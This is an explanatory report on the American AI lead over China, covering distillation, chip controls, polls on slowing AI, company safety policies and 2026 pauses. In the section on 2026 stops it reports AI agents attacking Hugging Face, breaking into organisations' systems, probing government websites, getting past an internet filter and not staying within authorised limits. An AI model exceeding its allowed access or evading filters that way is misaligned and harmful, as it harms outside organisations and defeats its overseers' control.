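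Chinese companies might need less help than these estimates assume if they get more out of each chip. They have made advances in efficiency, such as DeepSeek's redesign of how a model stores information about earlier text. ChinaTalk replies that American companies can adopt such ideas too. It also cites Epoch researcher Anson Ho's argument that developers with more chips can run more experiments, so those with fewer are unlikely to find improvements faster.

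Ideas also spread without distillation. Epoch AI describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Holding models back would not stop researchers from changing jobs or talking to each other. Limiting research would leave fewer new ideas to spread, as in Gan's model.

Better Chinese chips would directly reduce the American advantage. At IFP's rate, quadrupling China's computing power relative to that of the United States would shorten the American lead from computing power by 6.5 months. That would be hard to do with domestic chips alone, because 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China,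 but that because of purchases, smuggling, foreign chip factories and renting, it has access to only 10 times as much. How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead therefore depends partly on how well export controls work.

Theft could erase the lead much faster. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model instead of samples of its answers. Fist and colleagues say that AI companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced states from doing this. Withholding a model from release does not protect it from theft, and a thief would gain more if the true lag were larger. Parrack argues that a slowdown would give companies time to improve their security, and that the United States cannot rely on its lead without better security. China would still need enough chips to run a stolen model widely.

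There is little evidence about how much distillation helps Chinese models. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, but that count does not show how much the companies' own models improved. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, examined Anthropic's earlier accusations and found the likely impact "very mixed". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they introduce new restrictions.

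The effect probably varies between companies. Interconnected argues that developers inside large technology companies can use data from the company's other businesses, so they need distillation less than start-ups do. But Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in three months.

American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that resellers in China offer access to Claude and sometimes sell users' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect its coding skills, because customers need to see the code it writes and the actions it takes. If the safeguards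 hold, China will have less to lose from a release delay.

Lost revenue could weaken American companies in the longer run. The Hoover Institution says their high revenue and plentiful chips attract researchers from around the world, including from China. Some might go elsewhere if research were capped, though Chinese companies could not offer more computing power than American ones unless the cap were severe. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ChinaTalk expects release delays and research limits to hurt American companies, but doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the lost sales. Under a research cap, American companies could also use the spare chips to serve more customers.

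### Whether China could take the lead

Forecasters have more often predicted that China will catch up with the United States than that it will overtake it. Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, while the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that China appeared to be erasing the American lead.

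The AI Futures Project describes how China could go further by concentrating its computing power in one project. Training a single model depends less on a country's total computing power than on how much of it one project can use. In the scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's computing power and puts two thirds of it, or 10 percent of the world total, into one national effort. OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and Google about 15 percent, not all of it for AI. China could then match or overtake companies in a country with five times as much computing power. A slowdown that restricted each American company while China pooled its chips would therefore be much riskier than it appears from the national ratios.

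Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese media cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap with the leader and would make it hard to overtake it. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies that had relied on copying would have to learn to find new directions themselves. They might do so, since a slowdown would leave less to copy and make original research more worthwhile.

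### Chinese views of a slowdown

Chinese commentators mostly see the American proposals as an attempt to hold China back. Dario Amodei called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation along with a slowdown. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants only the others to do so. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and confrontation. Xiao writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that slowing competitors is becoming as important to Washington as staying ahead.

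Tighter controls would help the United States keep its lead while it slowed down alone, but these reactions suggest they would also make China less willing to join a shared slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

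### Data that would narrow the range

American companies could narrow the range of estimates of the true lag by telling a trusted auditor when they finish each model. Figures for the computing power each company uses for research would show whether 16 to 1 or 3.5 to 1 is closer to the ratio that matters. Researchers could also measure the value of distillation by training two otherwise identical large models, one with a rival model's answers and one without.

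If the new safeguards against distillation hold and IFP is right, the lag should grow from about 6.5 months towards 13. If it stays near 6.5, either distillation mattered less than IFP thinks or Chinese companies found a way around the safeguards. Only data on how much model output those companies still collect could show which. The chip rule of November 2026 makes the result harder to interpret because it could also lengthen the lag.

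## Polls, company policies and government decisions on pausing

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, while their government cites competition with China as a reason to continue. If rivalry makes people less willing to slow down, fewer should choose caution when a poll question mentions a rival. Pollsters have asked enough versions of the question since 2023 to allow a rough comparison.

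### Polls with and without a rival

In 2025 Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition with China, to survey Americans. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted it to prioritize developing AI quickly, even if that meant fewer such rules. The question did not mention any other country.

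Two other polls that did not mention rivals had similar results. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covers a survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, in which 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

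In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* in The Straits Times. That question did not mention a rival. On another that did, respondents had to say whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll that named China. Respondents chose between using the American lead to impose safety restrictions on every country and building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

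| Poll | Sample | Rival named | Cautious answer | Opposite answer | Cautious share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | None | Slow down, 72% | Speed up, 8% | 90% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | None | Keep safety rules, 80% | Put speed first, 9% | 90% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | None | Too fast, 64% | Too slow, 8% | 89% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | None | Slowing is good, 55% | Slowing is bad, 13% | 81% |
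| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | The same adults | The rest of the world | Develop safely, 73% | Stay ahead, 23% | 76% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 voters | China | Restrict every country, 50% | Outpace China, 23% | 68% |

The cautious option has more support in every row, but its lead is smaller when the question names a rival. The two Reuters/Ipsos questions make the best comparison because the same people answered both, and the results differ by only five percentage points. Other differences in the wording may explain even that gap.

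The wording of the cautious option can affect poll results more than the mention of China. In the 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Support fell to 50 percent when the cautious option was to enforce restrictions on every country. Both questions involved a race between countries, so rivalry alone cannot explain the drop.

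Other pollsters mentioned the possible drawbacks of caution in their questions. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. In the company's polling a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI, but most also preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

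A group that leans the opposite way from the AI Policy Institute also found only minority support for rapid AI development. America's New Majority Project (2024) surveyed 2,000 registered voters with Gingrich360, former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. It asked whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. The group concluded that the threat of China leading in AI can soften support for limits, but that rapid development remains a minority position.

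### Wanting to slow down and stay ahead

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 American adults in mid-September, most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A country can slow down and still stay ahead if its lead is large enough, as the United States' lead is.

Few Americans realise that the United States leads China in AI. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 12 percent think the United States is ahead, while 36 percent think China is. Another 18 percent consider them about equal, and most of the rest are unsure. People who think their country is behind are probably more reluctant to slow down, so better information about the American lead might raise support for caution.

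Most people want the United States to lead in AI, but many do not feel strongly about it. Pew found that 43 percent consider it extremely or very important and 34 percent somewhat important. The combined 77 percent is close to the 79 percent who told Gallup that having more advanced AI than other countries was important. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

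Groups that care more about leadership worry less about speed. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called leadership extremely or very important. In the AP-NORC poll, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Adults under 30 care least about leadership. Seventy percent of them think AI is moving too fast, compared with 60 percent of people aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). These results fit the idea that rivalry makes people less willing to slow down, but the groups also differ in other ways, such as how much they trust the president.

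### An experiment on arms-race messages

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment that assigned articles to people at random to isolate the effect of each message. Everyone read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read a short article arguing that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, while others read one of two articles warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.

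The argument for staying ahead had little effect on people's views. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 percent in response to one of the warnings, which quoted Elon Musk. Many respondents saw no conflict between investing more and cooperating with China, and answers to the questions about investment and cooperation were almost uncorrelated.

The experiment can't show what happens when people first hear about a rival, because even the comparison group read about the arms race. Its questions were also about military investment and cooperation, whereas a pause would affect all advanced AI. A better experiment would describe the same pause to three groups, telling one that China would continue, another that China would pause too, and the third nothing about China. The difference in support between the first two groups would show how much support depends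 on China's choice.

Pollsters ask directly about pausing less often than they ask about rules or speed. Roussel and colleagues cite a finding that about 60 percent of Americans supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The institute campaigns for such measures. People who support a six-month pause might not accept the much longer pauses in some proposals.

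### Opinion in China

Surveys in China show strong support for regulating AI but provide little evidence of public views on pausing it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries and finds the highest agreement that AI requires regulation in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The question did not cover whether regulation should slow development.

Students at elite Chinese universities are optimistic about AI and also support regulating it. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85.31 percent wanted the government to regulate it, according to a copy of the *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The foundation's version gives the second figure as 31 percent, apparently because the "85." was left out, since both versions describe the support as strong.

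People who trust the government to manage AI may see less need for a pause. In a 2023 KPMG study that Axios cites, 86 percent of people in China were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 49 percent in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government.

### What the companies promised

Two leading American companies have safety policies that take their competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that the company requires for dangerous capabilities, and since April 2025 it has included a clause on rivals. When OpenAI published the framework, it said that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have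 to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less once a similar model is available without them. But the requirement to stay stricter than the rival would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If they rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 3, OpenAI could lower them to 4. Whether it did so would depend on its own judgement of the overall risk.

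In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Journalists reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

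Anthropic's change is direct evidence that competition can reduce willingness to pause. But the competition is mainly between companies, and a leading American developer's closest rivals are usually American. A common rule for American developers could therefore remove much of the pressure not to pause, even if China did not join.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work a few months later. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

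| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What preceded the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | The break-ins during tests |
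| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards, announced by 25 September | An agent got past an internet filter during training |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |

Reports differ on what caused OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI's account describes an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

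The August and September stops slowed development. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed its deployment, but OpenAI could in principle keep improving the model. OpenAI still deployed a new system between the pauses, when it began releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's competitors did not stop when it did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Developers prepare models over months, so these dates do not show that either company sped up to take advantage. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

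OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work without any promise from American or Chinese competitors to do the same. This contradicts a strong version of the argument against pausing, that no company will stop while its rivals can continue. GPT-6.1 Astra is a particularly clear counterexample, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. According to Pointer, OpenAI also postponed its plans to sell shares to the public this year.

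A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a company loses little from these stops compared with a long pause. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of China's seven-month lag, and a company that pauses one kind of training can often use its chips for something else. OpenAI's September pause was broader but still covered only the company's most capable models.

The reasons for stopping were also unusually immediate. A company whose agents have broken into another organisation may face legal claims and lose customers if it carries on, so it has a selfish reason to stop even if its rivals do not. A pause to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen is harder to justify to investors, and most of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

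### Calls for pacing and the official replies

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that developers should pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed the essay. Admitting evaluators makes a company's work easier to check but does not oblige the company to slow down.

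Qi recounts that Amodei told CBS the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. American officials treated that possibility as a decisive objection to slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create but that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and also said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump also said that America would keep its lead over China.

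On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no common limit on the pace of development. A government could support it without giving up its ambition to stay ahead.

The US and Chinese governments had agreed a few days earlier to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next exchange was due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one says AI. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits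 and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither of the quoted passages mentions a pause or a limit on development.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to have a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Bessent said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings, but that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. In the same month, the United States tightened its controls on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

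Shared methods for testing whether a model is dangerous could help a later agreement between the two sides. A channel for reporting incidents could make each government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But neither would show whether the other side had stopped training its most advanced models, as a pause would require.

China also has reasons to resist binding limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* interprets China's position paper on global AI governance as ruling out enforceable ceilings on the country's progress. China's 2023 rules for public chatbots dropped a broad licensing requirement from an earlier draft, a change that some scholars attribute partly to competition. The final rules still imposed strict content controls.

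### Rivalry as a reason and as an excuse

Officials and companies that cite China may be giving their real reason or defending a choice they would make anyway. An article in Transformer argues that such excuses are common, drawing on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

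The argument has since been used to support many policies that companies wanted. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in AI companies, paid for the website of the campaign against the bill.

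*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, extends the argument to data centres, which are unpopular with many of the people who would live near them. It cites the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was planning an enormous data centre in Utah when he said that stopping their construction would let China lead. His financial interest is a reason to doubt his motives, but it does not make his claim about China false.

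Timing is better evidence of an excuse. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump right. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 cannot have been the original reason, although he may already have been worried about China in general.

People also use the rivalry to defend opposite policies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cites China as a reason for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's interests, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors but take customers away from Nvidia.

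Other evidence suggests that the fear of falling behind rivals is often sincere. Biden's officials restricted chip exports even though American chipmakers lost sales. Anthropic tied its willingness to pause to its lead over competitors, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, brought up China while arguing for a slowdown. He had little reason to invent an obstacle to his own proposal, though citing China also helps his case for the chip controls he wants.

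Companies' fear of their competitors is therefore better documented than China's effect on the government's choice. Johnson's belief that companies can regulate themselves would be a reason to oppose a moratorium even without a Chinese rival. Some officials also doubt that AGI is close, so they may see little danger and no reason to pause, whatever China does. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

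An excuse can still have effects if the other country believes it. The Action Plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, and a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. Chinese officials might then support faster development, which would give American officials a better reason to fear China.

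If China made a credible offer to accept limits verified by inspection, the American response would help distinguish the two explanations. An American government whose only objection to pausing was the fear of being overtaken should become more willing to pause. If it refused even though the inspections looked reliable, its objections would probably have more to do with regulation, commercial interests or doubts about the danger.
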